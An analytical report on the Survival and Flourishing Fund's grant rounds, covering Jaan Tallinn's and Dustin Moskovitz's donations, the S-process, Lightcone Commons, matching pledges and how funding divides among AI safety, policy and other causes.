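The money on SFF's list equals 84% of what Tallinn reported for 2020 and 2021, 67% for 2023 and 77% for 2024. These percentages are rough because his years don't quite match SFF's. For instance, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) lists $1.9 million for organisations that pass money on, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. SFF's 2021 rounds list $2.8 million from him for those two funds alone, so he probably paid part of it in 2022.

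In a quick reply in the comment thread with his critic, Tallinn gave a different estimate, saying that about half of his philanthropy wasn't on SFF's list. This is hard to reconcile with his yearly reports, as the unlisted part would have been nearer a quarter in 2024. The lower figure for 2023 makes sense because the list omits most of Lightspeed's money.

### Where the money comes from

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. The notes to his interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, describe him as a billionaire. His pledge and his gift to Faculty AI suggest that he has held a large amount of ether.

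Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, and critics ask why people who fear AI would help to build it. Tallinn describes his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and he gives three reasons: prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his refusal would hardly slow them down; he donates more when he is richer; and his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well.

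The first reason is the weakest. Ordinary venture capitalists might well have replaced Tallinn's money, but his critic argued that he and Moskovitz also gave Anthropic their approval as people known to care about safety. Tallinn conceded that this may have helped the company recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, had turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly because owning shares might bias him. Tallinn called the criticism fair. He had discussed the investment with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before making it. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

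Tallinn has not said that Anthropic's success is connected to a particular SFF round. When asked whether he had managed to take any profits out of the company, which was then private, he answered only that illiquidity was "a big constraint" on his philanthropy. A stake that is valuable on paper cannot fund grants until he finds a buyer. He admitted that his plan to invest first and give later won't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon.

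Tallinn confirmed a general link between his assets and SFF's totals. When a critic asked whether liquidity was the reason SFF's rounds didn't fund more of what the evaluators wanted, he agreed that it was and also cited the price of cryptocurrency. His listed giving rose fivefold in 2021, when his minimum went from about $2 million to $14.4 million. It is unclear whether ether explains the increase, because he comfortably exceeded the minimum in both years and hasn't said what he sold to pay for the grants.

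In April 2022, Tallinn wrote that if ether kept its price, he would have to give more than the S-process alone could handle. But three years later, he described SFF's money as "ridiculously contested". By then he had promised at least $10 million for the 2025 round, and he eventually committed more than three times that.

The 2025 budget didn't cover everything the Recommenders liked. Tallinn points out that the S-process has no hard cut-off, so there would always have been something to fund with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes where more money could have gone, and SFF published it in the hope that other donors would provide some.

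## Other donors and how they joined

Five donors besides Tallinn and SFF itself have paid for grants in SFF's rounds. Four of them gave $4.4 million between 2020 and 2024, about 3% of the total SFF lists through 2025. The fifth, Dustin Moskovitz, gave $29 million in 2026. These figures are sums of the entries on SFF's home page on 16 November 2026.

### How two Funders share a round

Recommenders enter one set of valuations for all Funders, but each Funder decides separately how much to trust each Recommender. If one Funder mostly trusts a Recommender who likes think tanks, and another mostly trusts one who likes mathematicians, the same valuations produce quite different sets of grants.

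When both Funders want to pay for the same organisation, each has a reason to wait for the other. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that uses the S-process, contrasts this with investing, where everybody wants to go first because early investors get more shares for the same money. A donor does better by going last, because if someone else pays for the project that everyone likes, the donor can spend more on projects that nobody else wants.

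The S-process deals with this by splitting costs in proportion to budgets, as Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*, his launch post for the platform. For example, if one Funder has $10 million, another has $5 million, and both would support a project up to $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000 respectively. If the smaller Funder thinks the project deserves $150,000, that Funder pays the remaining $60,000 alone. The same rule applies between Recommenders who like the same organisation.

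Three sources funded SFF's 2020-H1 round, and five organisations received grants from all three. The table shows those five and two others, with amounts in thousands of dollars and, in brackets, each grant's percentage of its source's total for the round.

| Recipient | SFF's own account | Tallinn | McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 290 (45%) | 110 (12%) | 30 (12%) |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 20 (3%) | 280 (30%) | 40 (16%) |
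| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | 120 (18%) | 60 (7%) | 20 (8%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 120 (18%) | 30 (3%) | 30 (12%) |
| Future of Life Institute | 100 (15%) | 30 (3%) | 10 (4%) |
| The Future Society | – | 130 (14%) | 30 (12%) |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | – | 90 (10%) | 50 (20%) |

Tallinn and McCaleb gave the same share of their money to LessWrong, while SFF gave almost half of its money. The pattern is nearly reversed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

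Each column reflects what the other donors gave as well as what that donor liked. Once SFF's account had given LessWrong $290,000, another dollar for LessWrong was worth less to every donor, and Tallinn's money could do more elsewhere. SFF may have thought highly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and still left most of its funding to Tallinn.

### The first four donors

Jed McCaleb, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was the first outside donor. He gave $250,000 in each half of 2020, $243,000 in 2021-H1 and $250,000 in 2021-H2, for a total of $993,000. He seems to have had a fixed budget of $250,000 per round. Tallinn's contributions grew about tenfold over the same four rounds, so McCaleb's share of the money fell from 14% to under 3%.

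McCaleb's grants became more concentrated, though not steadily. In 2020-H1 he gave ten organisations $10,000 to $50,000 each. In 2020-H2 he gave the Topos Institute $144,000, well over half of his money that round. Tallinn gave Topos almost the same amount, $151,000, from a budget nearly eleven times the size of McCaleb's. In 2021-H1 McCaleb divided his money among seven organisations, all of which Tallinn also funded.

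In 2021-H2 McCaleb's whole $250,000 went to BERI's collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, and Tallinn added $248,000. The amounts look more like an agreement between the two donors to split the funding than the output of a simulation, although SFF's list doesn't explain them. This was McCaleb's last grant through SFF.

SFF itself was still a donor in 2020. One grant from 2020-H2, $218,000 for a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is listed under the unexplained source "SAF". This is probably a misprint for SFF, because adding the grant to SFF's others in that round gives $650,000, exactly what SFF gave in 2020-H1. If so, SFF's account paid out $1.3 million in 2020, including this grant.

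The Casey and Family Foundation has one entry, $500,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021-H2. Tallinn gave Lightcone $380,000 in the same round. Since the foundation funded nothing else, it may have chosen Lightcone directly instead of relying on the Recommenders.

The next outside donor was the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies. It had received money from SFF's rounds in 2019 and 2020, and in 2023-H2 it came back as a Funder with $1.55 million. It supported only four of the 47 entries:

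- $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- $365,000 for The Future Society, which works on AI policy
- $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab
- $162,000 for AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop

Three of the four recipients are policy organisations, and the institute provided nearly all the money for them. Tallinn gave those three $60,000, $11,000 and $1,000. The fourth, AI Impacts, received $179,000 from Tallinn and a similar amount from the institute. Both the Funders and the Recommenders provided the numerical inputs used to set the amounts in that round, so the institute's priorities could shape its grants quite directly.

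The Future of Life Institute gave another $1 million in the 2024 hardware round. Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the drug-discovery company Recursion, gave $400,000. In that round, Tallinn funded four grants, all to companies, and the institute funded five, all to universities and other research organisations.

Borgeson contributed between $1,000 and $135,000 to each of the nine grants, and $333,000 of his money went to the companies. The split between Tallinn and the institute matches the recipients' legal form so exactly that it was probably for convenience, since a charity can usually give to a university with much less paperwork than to a business.

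### Dustin Moskovitz in 2026

Moskovitz's $29.03 million is more than six times what the other four donors gave combined. He contributed to 70 of the 115 entries in the 2026 Main Round. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* named only Tallinn as the Funder, so applicants had no reason to write with Moskovitz in mind, and he probably joined after applications had opened.

Moskovitz's total assumes that the second amount listed for each joint grant is his. SFF lists the donors as "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz", followed by two unlabelled amounts. SFF gave the amounts in the same order as the names in 2023-H2, when its announcement confirmed how much each donor had given to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The matching pledges are also consistent with this order, since all of those in joint grants belong to the first amount and Tallinn was the donor behind every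 pledge in 2025.

If so, none of Moskovitz's money depends on the recipient's fundraising, but about $9 million of Tallinn's $34.1 million is in pledges that do. Without those pledges, Tallinn's contribution is $25.1 million, which is less than Moskovitz's.

The two men's largest grants went to different places. These are the six largest from each, in millions of dollars, with matching pledges counted in full:

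| Recipient | Moskovitz | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 3.011 | 0.671 |
| Effective Institutions Project | 1.723 | 0.469 |
| AI Alignment Foundation | 1.541 | 0.306 |
| Palisade Research | 1.360 | 0.482 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | 1.246 | 0.355 |
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation | 1.168 | 0.190 |
| Oath Technologies | 0.243 | 2.732 |
| Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) | – | 2.201 |
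| Atlas Computing | 0.727 | 2.049 |
| AI Futures Project | – | 1.305 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 0.003 | 1.079 |
| Foresight Institute | 0.051 | 1.062 |

The ten largest donations from each man have no recipient in common. Moskovitz gave more in 46 of the 70 entries where both gave.

Longevity and biosecurity stand out among Moskovitz's grants. He gave $1.9 million to two groups working against ageing, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, while Tallinn gave them $203,000. He also gave $1.56 million to SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Tallinn gave those two groups $61,000. Dovetail, a small mathematical research group, received $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn.

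He gave nothing to 45 recipients, which received $15 million from Tallinn. They include METR, which measures what AI systems can do, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI's development, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which received $826,000 from Tallinn. They also include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

At first sight, then, Moskovitz cares about biosecurity and Tallinn doesn't. The previous year's grants make that unlikely, because Tallinn gave SecureBio and SecureDNA almost $2.3 million in 2025. Several organisations have a similar history (in thousands of dollars):

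| Recipient | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | 1,500 | 30 | 662 |
| SecureBio | 754 | 31 | 896 |
| FAR AI | 919 | 104 | 771 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 572 | 10 | 465 |
| James Payor | 202 | 9 | 198 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 777 | 254 | 785 |

James Payor, who leads a small research project on formal verification, is the clearest example of a grantee whose main donor changed while his funding stayed about the same. He received $202,000 in 2025, all from Tallinn, and $207,000 in 2026, nearly all from Moskovitz.

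Some recipients of Tallinn's very small grants may have already received more from him through Speculation Grants, but the $505,000 gap between the announced and listed totals for 2026 is probably too small for this to explain the pattern.

Moskovitz's money made the round bigger and seems to have freed some of Tallinn's for other organisations. Tallinn's support for METR rose from $548,000 to $2.2 million, although well over half of the new amount is a matching pledge. His support for the Singapore AI Safety Hub nearly tripled, and the Legal Safety Lab's grant rose from $101,000 to $771,000. Moskovitz gave to none of the three. Some of these organisations may have made a better case in 2026, so it isn't possible to say how much of the change was due to Moskovitz's money.

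### Why he might have chosen differently

SFF's grant list doesn't include reasons for Moskovitz's choices, and the S-process allows several explanations. The most likely is that he trusted different Recommenders. If the people he trusted most ranked Lightcone high and METR low, his money would have followed their rankings, even if he had no opinion about METR himself. A Recommender might also have ranked METR low because it could easily raise money elsewhere.

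Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, which gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025. His SFF grants equal roughly 7% of that amount. He may have left some organisations to Coefficient because it already supports them, or used SFF to fund ones that Coefficient's staff would not have picked.

The second idea has some appeal, since SFF gave Moskovitz a panel of judges who don't work for him. Habryka told Chen that GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew, laid out its reasoning so openly that a donor could check it. He thought this was one of the things that led Moskovitz to trust the organisation to distribute much larger sums. In an SFF round, Moskovitz could similarly see the evaluations and proposed grants before paying for anything.

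He seems willing to fund Anthropic's critics even though he invested in the company. He gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn, who also invested in Anthropic, gave PauseAI Global $1 million.

That shared investment limits how much a second large donor protects SFF, because both men could have less to give at the same time if AI companies lost most of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both are heavily exposed to AI, though he gives no figures. He asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One quoted an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less, because money for AI safety could be less valuable if AI had stalled.

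High share prices could instead bring in many new donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links a further $40 billion a year to two companies' stock-market listings. That is a hundred times what Coefficient gave for AI safety in 2025, so the figure is better treated as a sign of excitement than as a forecast. But Anthropic has since gone public, and some of its staff and early investors have said they want to give money away.

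### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, designed Lightcone Commons for such people. Lightcone Infrastructure launched the platform in 2026, and anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Donors rank evaluators, evaluators rank projects, and the software divides the cost of the grants among the donors, much as in an SFF round.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains why he thinks new donors need this. Without it, he argues, they will tend to give to safe, well-known organisations or to cautious foundations that all make the same mistakes. Others will fall for con artists or take years to give anything. He also expects them to be busy and to worry that friends will treat them differently once people know they are giving money away.

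Mowshowitz isn't neutral, since he is one of the platform's paid evaluators, but he was also a Recommender in SFF's 2026 round, his fourth. He says the round had more money and much better opportunities than before, and that he would have been happy for his choices to get "vastly more" than was available. Over 200 applications were left after the first selection. SFF expects Recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round, which allows nine minutes per application if none of that time goes to meetings. He says he has sometimes spent several times as long and still felt short of time.

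Habryka listed these tentative pledges for the first round:

- $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other donors gave $10 million
- about $5 million from Moskovitz, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund
- about $300,000 from two individuals, Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller

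These add up to about $24 million. Tallinn's share is around 40%, compared with over 80% in SFF's rounds. His condition also made Moskovitz's pledge unusually important, because the other donors had promised about $9.3 million, slightly too little to release Tallinn's $10 million.

Some of the remaining money isn't entirely independent of Tallinn either. SFF lists $2.8 million from him to the Long-Term Future Fund between 2021 and 2023 and $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund in 2024.

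Tallinn has made a similar offer for a prize. Survival and Flourishing Corp will pay $5 million to $20 million for setting up inspections in which leading AI companies check one another's security under independent supervision. Tallinn promises $5 million outright, plus one dollar for every two that other donors give, up to another $5 million. The prize would reach its maximum if other donors gave $10 million.

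Lightcone Commons drops several of SFF's rules. An application doesn't need a Speculation Grant to get full consideration. Evaluators can skip meetings and ignore subjects they know nothing about. It has no tracks, and asking for a matching pledge gives an applicant no automatic advantage. Nobody can block another donor's grant. Habryka told Chen that SFF had become "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allows, and most of these changes reflect that complaint.

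Donors on the platform can leave at any time before a round ends, and if one changes a budget or a ranking, the others can respond. The round closes only when every donor has approved their own final grants. Each then has two months to send the money, and Habryka will permanently exclude anyone who doesn't. Enforcement matters more with eight donors than with one, because each has agreed to an amount assuming that the others will pay their share.

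Donors also pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. Very large donors pay lower rates. At the standard rates, the platform would receive $600,000 and evaluators $400,000 from a $20 million round if donors delegated all of it. Paying evaluators may well attract better ones and get them to work more hours. But it also rewards them for being persuasive as well as for being right, because their income depends on how much money donors entrust to them.

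The first evaluators on Lightcone Commons also have close ties to likely recipients. Habryka is an evaluator, and his organisation received the largest grant in SFF's 2026 round. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yafah Edelman is from Epoch AI. Both organisations have had SFF grants. Caleb Parikh manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and heads the Long-Term Future Fund, so he is advising a round in which his funds are donors. SFF has the same problem, but its donors can at least rely on every Recommender having glanced at every application. Lightcone Commons donors have to judge for themselves how much of an evaluator's enthusiasm comes from knowing the applicants.

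By default, every donor and evaluator can see each evaluator's ranking, and Habryka encourages evaluators to argue in writing or in recorded debates. He suggests that a donor who doesn't know an evaluator spend about ten hours on this material before deciding whom to trust. For a donor who would rather choose projects without any evaluator, he suggests about 50 hours.

Lightcone Commons has since decided its first grants and published a report on the round. It plans to announce the next set around 23 January 2027, and Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds after that.

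## Matching pledges

SFF has tried to attract outside donors with matching pledges, which the Funder pays only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. Tallinn put more than a quarter of his 2025 funding into these pledges, and about the same share in 2026.

### How a pledge works

On its application form, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks applicants who want a matching pledge for a matching rate, a deadline, the amount of outside donations they want the Funder to match, and a baseline. The baseline is the amount they would like as an ordinary grant before any pledge begins.

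The rate is the number of dollars the Funder pays for each outside dollar, so a lower rate means more fundraising. For a pledge of $90,000, it works like this:

| Rate | Donations needed to claim all $90,000 | Recipient's total | Funder's payment if the recipient raises only $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | $180,000 | $270,000 | $15,000 |
| 1x | $90,000 | $180,000 | $30,000 |
| 3x | $30,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 |

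SFF illustrates the baseline with a fictional Beta Institute, which wants $35,000 as an ordinary, unconditional grant and a 2x match on $50,000 of donations, so its pledge can't exceed $100,000. If the institute receives a recommendation of $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant. A recommendation of $100,000 is split into a $35,000 ordinary grant and a $65,000 pledge. At $250,000, the pledge reaches its $100,000 limit and the other $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

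Applicants accept these conditions because asking for a pledge improves their chances. The software first runs the round as if there were no pledges. It then uses the Recommenders' numbers to calculate how much good each applicant's grant would do alone, and how much it would do with the outside money the pledge should attract. It divides the second figure by the first, multiplies every Recommender's valuation of the applicant by the result, and runs the round again.

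If every dollar were equally useful and the recipient were certain to claim the full pledge, a grant made entirely as a pledge would get a multiplier of 5 at the lowest rate, 0.25x, 3 at 0.5x, 2 at 1x and 1.33 at 3x. Real multipliers should be smaller, because extra dollars are usually worth less than the first ones and SFF allows for the chance that a recipient won't claim the full pledge.

Recipients submit their donation records after each quarter. They can claim part of a pledge, but each quarterly payment must be at least $10,000. The minimum matters most to small groups. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had a 1x pledge of $26,000 and told donors it needed at least $10,000 from them to receive any of it.

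### Which donations count

Donations must arrive between the announcement and the deadline, and they can't come directly or indirectly from SFF or from a Funder of the round. Grants from large foundations count, as do donations promised before the pledge existed, and donors don't need to have heard of the pledge. Applicants may exclude a regular donor to push themselves to find new ones.

A recipient can therefore earn a pledge with money it would have received anyway. In 2025, RAND, a large American research organisation, received $1 million outright and a 1x matching pledge of $22,000. It would almost certainly have raised another $22,000 without the pledge. An organisation expecting $4 million from a foundation could request a 0.25x match on that money, get the largest boost from the software, and collect up to $1 million without finding a new donor. It is unclear whether any organisation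 has done this, but the software would count the foundation's money as a result of the pledge even though the pledge did nothing to attract it.

### The amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the $9.71 million in 2025 pledges into $8.83 million of new money and $0.88 million that it had already awarded as Speculation Grants, which also depended on matching donations.

The announcement's table of pledges covers only the new money. The largest pledge in it, $1.392 million, is for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The second largest, $994,000, is for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

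The Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page adds the conditional Speculation Grants of three recipients, which puts Palisade Research ahead of PIBBSS. Its 29 pledges come to $9.39 million, about $0.3 million less than SFF's own total. These are the eight largest, in thousands of dollars, with the donations each recipient needed at its chosen rate:

| Recipient | Pledge | Rate | Donations needed | Deadline |
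|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1,607 | 1x | 1,607 | 31 December 2025 |
| Palisade Research | 1,123 | 1x | 1,123 | 31 March 2026 |
| PIBBSS | 994 | 1x | 994 | 30 June 2026 |
| FAR AI | 719 | 0.25x | 2,876 | 30 September 2026 |
| GovAI | 696 | 0.25x | 2,784 | 30 September 2026 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 650 | 0.25x | 2,600 | 31 March 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | 500 | 1x | 500 | 30 June 2026 |
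| METR | 428 | 1x | 428 | 30 September 2026 |

Of the 29 recipients, 22 chose a 1x match. Only the Flourishing Future Foundation went as high as 3x, so it could claim $270,000 by raising $90,000. The three recipients in the table and the Effective Institutions Project chose 0.25x. These four have about a quarter of the pledged money but needed almost 60% of the outside donations. To claim all the pledged money, the 29 recipients together had to raise about $16.4 million, assuming the announced rates also apply to the conditional Speculation Grants.

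MIRI's entire $1.607 million was a conditional matching pledge. For ten other recipients, including PIBBSS, FAR AI, GovAI and METR, unconditional funding only equaled the Speculation Grant they had already received, so any more money from the round depended on their own fundraising.

The 2026 pledges come to about $9.0 million across 39 entries. METR has the largest, $1.426 million, followed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with $650,000. Pledges make up 26% of Tallinn's money, compared with 27% in 2025, but only 14% of the whole round, which included Moskovitz's grants. The home page doesn't list the matching rates, so readers can't calculate from it how much the recipients need to raise.

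Moskovitz's arrival may also have made the 2026 pledges harder to earn. SFF's rules exclude donations from any organisation that a Funder of the round finances. Read literally, the rules would exclude the large grants that Coefficient Giving makes with Moskovitz's money. SFF may apply them less strictly, since the pledges are Tallinn's.

### Whether recipients earned their pledges

Every deadline for the 2025 pledges has passed, but the home page still lists each pledge at its maximum. The recipients' fundraising appeals are a better guide to how much was matched, although only MIRI's has a clear final result.

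MIRI (2025) told donors that it would receive SFF's $1.6 million only if they matched it. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1,802,437, enough to secure the whole pledge. Before 25 December, MIRI had received $514,853, less than a third of what it needed. The other $1.29 million arrived on or after that date, including $582,427 on the last day.

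AI Safety Camp still had up to $50,000 of its $110,000 matching pledge left to claim while its appeal was running, so at a 1x rate it had presumably already raised about $60,000 in eligible donations. Donors who gave through the funding platform Manifund had to email the camp a receipt and agree that SFF could contact them.

The evidence on the other large pledges is less clear. Palisade Research (2025), which studies whether AI systems might escape human control, promised to double donations up to $1,133,000, a figure that seems to include $10,000 SFF had given it outright. Palisade had about seven months of funding left that December. One of its donation pages, *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, had raised $52,667, less than 5% of what Palisade needed, but large donors would probably have given another way.

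Lightcone Infrastructure needed $2.6 million in donations to claim the full pledge. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), had raised $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. Meeting that goal would still have left part of the pledge unclaimed, unless other donations made up the difference.

### Counting pledges

Pledges account for $18.4 million of the $197.5 million in SFF's listed totals. If recipients claimed none of this money, the 2025 round would shrink from $34.3 million to $24.9 million and the 2026 Main Round from $63.1 million to $54.1 million. Unconditional funding more than doubled between those two rounds, while the listed total, which includes pledges, grew by 84%.

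The listed amount can also understate what a pledge achieved. MIRI's entry is $1.607 million, but its fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, including the match. SFF's list doesn't include the $1.8 million from other donors. Some of that money would have come without a pledge, so adding all of it to SFF's total would overstate the pledge's effect. It is probably best to report each pledge separately until the recipient confirms that it has been paid.

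### Whether pledges widen the donor base

SFF's first stated aim for the programme is to diversify funding for causes it has traditionally supported. It also wants to encourage other donors to give more and to let them partly determine the size of a grant. SFF kept the programme for 2026 with much the same aims.

MIRI's results are the best evidence that matching pledges can work. Of its roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the money, or about $685,000. The last-minute rush of donations is also consistent with people giving because the match was about to expire, and MIRI says many donors rallied to secure it.

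But there are other explanations. MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, so anyone who had become interested in its work since then could count as new. Its leaders had just published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. And 31 December is the end of the American tax year, when charities often receive more donations, with or without a match. Without a similar fundraiser that had no pledge to compare it with, it is hard to say how much of the $1.8 million was given because of SFF's offer.

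Large donors soon gave far more than the new ones. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its $6 million target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. His donation was more than five times what all 350 donors had given. Both gifts came too late to count towards the pledge, and neither is on SFF's list. MIRI now has more donors than before but depends heavily on Moskovitz.

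Leaving part of the decision to other donors also has a drawback, because an organisation with a famous book can appeal to the public much more easily than a small group doing technical research, even if the Recommenders think equally well of both. Applicants can allow for this by choosing a high rate or a large baseline, but then they get less help from the software.

### Further funding opportunities

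SFF also tries to reach outside donors through its lists of further funding opportunities, which it published after the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

For the 2025 list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and then with an extra $15 million. Tallinn had already entered how much he would trust each Recommender with the first $5 million. The larger scenario is more speculative because he had not done so for the next $10 million, and SFF divided it among the Recommenders in proportion to his earlier choices. SFF published only recommendations that came to at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the organisation's basic request.

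The 55 entries add up to about $4.9 million in the scenario with an extra $5 million and $14.2 million in the one with an extra $15 million. With the extra $5 million, SecureBio would have received the most, at $780,000, followed by Manifold for Charity, which runs Manifund, with $580,000 and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence with $360,000. Neither of the last two had received anything in the 2025 round itself. METR would have received only $220,000 with the extra $5 million, but $1.21 million with the extra $15 million, the most of any organisation.

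It did not consistently predict what SFF's Funders would do next. METR and SecureBio both received larger grants in 2026, but Manifold for Charity and the association do not appear in that round's results.

SFF asks donors who make a significant contribution after reading the list to get in touch, so it relies on them to learn whether the list works. For matching pledges, it at least has the donation records. A donor could use both the list and a matching pledge. For example, METR's 2025 pledge was open until the end of September 2026, so an outside donor who gave METR the suggested $1.21 million before then could also have released all $428,000 of Tallinn's pledge.

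## How the money divides by cause

About 70% of the money listed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds has gone to work on AI. Most of the rest went to rationalist and effective altruist organisations and to other causes, such as biosecurity. AI's share rose from 14% in 2019 to about 80% since 2024. The split within AI has changed sharply. Policy work received half of all the money in 2025, and technical research received nearly half in 2026.

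SFF doesn't sort its grants by cause. The figures in this section come from assigning each entry on its home page to one of five categories. Another reader could reasonably assign some entries differently.

### The sorting rules

- Technical AI safety covers research on making AI systems safe, testing them and securing the hardware they run on, plus programmes that train researchers.
- AI policy and advocacy covers law, standards, lobbying and campaigning, as well as research on AI strategy and journalism about AI.
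- Community institutions are rationalist and effective altruist organisations, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, and funds that pass grants on to others.
- Causes other than AI include biosecurity, longevity, food security and election reform.
- Mixed-risk institutes study or campaign on several existential risks at once, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did.

Each entry goes into a single category with its full amount, including any matching pledge. If SFF names a project, the category depends on the project, not its host. For example, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has its AI strategy team under policy and its team on philosophical worldviews under community institutions.

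Nearly all the grants are for general support, which is the main difficulty in dividing them by cause. A grant to the Center for AI Safety can pay for experiments or for a public statement, and the list doesn't show which. The center has a separate lobbying arm with its own entries, so here the center counts as technical and the lobbying arm as policy. Most organisations don't separate their technical and policy work this way.

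Some recipients also change their work. MIRI spent most of its history on the mathematics of aligning AI before it turned to campaigning, so this report counts it as technical through 2024 and as policy from 2025. The exact year hardly affects the totals, because MIRI received only $54,000 in 2024.

A few recipients are obscure. In 2025, Medronho, Missing Measures, Augur and the Mindstream Project received $1.16 million between them. They count as technical here. Without them, the technical share for that year would be 27% instead of 31%.

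### Shares and amounts

Amounts are in millions of dollars, with each category's share of the row in brackets.

| Round or year | Technical | Policy | Community | Other causes | Mixed-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.10 (6%) | 0.14 (8%) | 0.84 (47%) | 0.36 (20%) | 0.36 (20%) |
| 2020 | 1.96 (36%) | 0.35 (6%) | 1.27 (23%) | 0.23 (4%) | 1.62 (30%) |
| 2021 | 5.42 (28%) | 3.72 (19%) | 6.31 (33%) | 2.84 (15%) | 1.09 (6%) |
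| 2022 | 7.83 (43%) | 2.38 (13%) | 3.11 (17%) | 4.59 (25%) | 0.31 (2%) |
| 2023-H1 | 11.69 (58%) | 1.55 (8%) | 2.97 (15%) | 3.29 (16%) | 0.58 (3%) |
| 2023-H2 | 3.99 (36%) | 3.10 (28%) | 1.88 (17%) | 2.08 (19%) | 0.11 (1%) |
| 2024 | 7.30 (37%) | 8.94 (45%) | 1.95 (10%) | 1.07 (5%) | 0.60 (3%) |
| 2025 | 10.51 (31%) | 17.55 (51%) | 2.69 (8%) | 3.59 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| 2026 Main Round | 30.68 (49%) | 18.53 (29%) | 5.66 (9%) | 7.40 (12%) | 0.88 (1%) |

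The 2019 row leaves out the $1.09 million Tallinn gave that year, and the 2023-H2 row leaves out most of the Lightspeed grants. The table also excludes the 2024 hardware round, whose Recommenders could choose only hardware projects, and the Initiative Committee, which isn't a round.

Policy organisations received about $1 million more in 2026 than in 2025, but their share of funding fell from 51% to 29% because technical funding almost tripled.

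Some of the decline for community institutions was real. They received $6.3 million in 2021 and less than $2 million in 2024. In 2026 they received $5.7 million, still less than in 2021, even though the 2026 round was more than three times as large as the two 2021 rounds combined.

Technical funding also fell in dollars, from $15.7 million in the two 2023 rounds to $7.3 million in 2024. Policy overtook it for the first time that year, but only if the hardware round is left out. If that round's $4.1 million is counted as technical, technical work leads policy by 48% to 37%. Including the Initiative Committee's $4 million for Mila would widen the gap. Policy's lead in 2025 does not depend on leaving out any such funding.

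### Why policy grew, and then technical research

Policy funding may have grown because another large donor had left gaps. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd describes the gaps he saw as a Recommender in the 2024 round. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, the rationalist community and outreach to high schools. It also wasn't fully funding think tanks outside the United States, and as a foundation it couldn't pay for political campaigns.

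Todd guesses that organisations in these gaps could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He estimates that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round.

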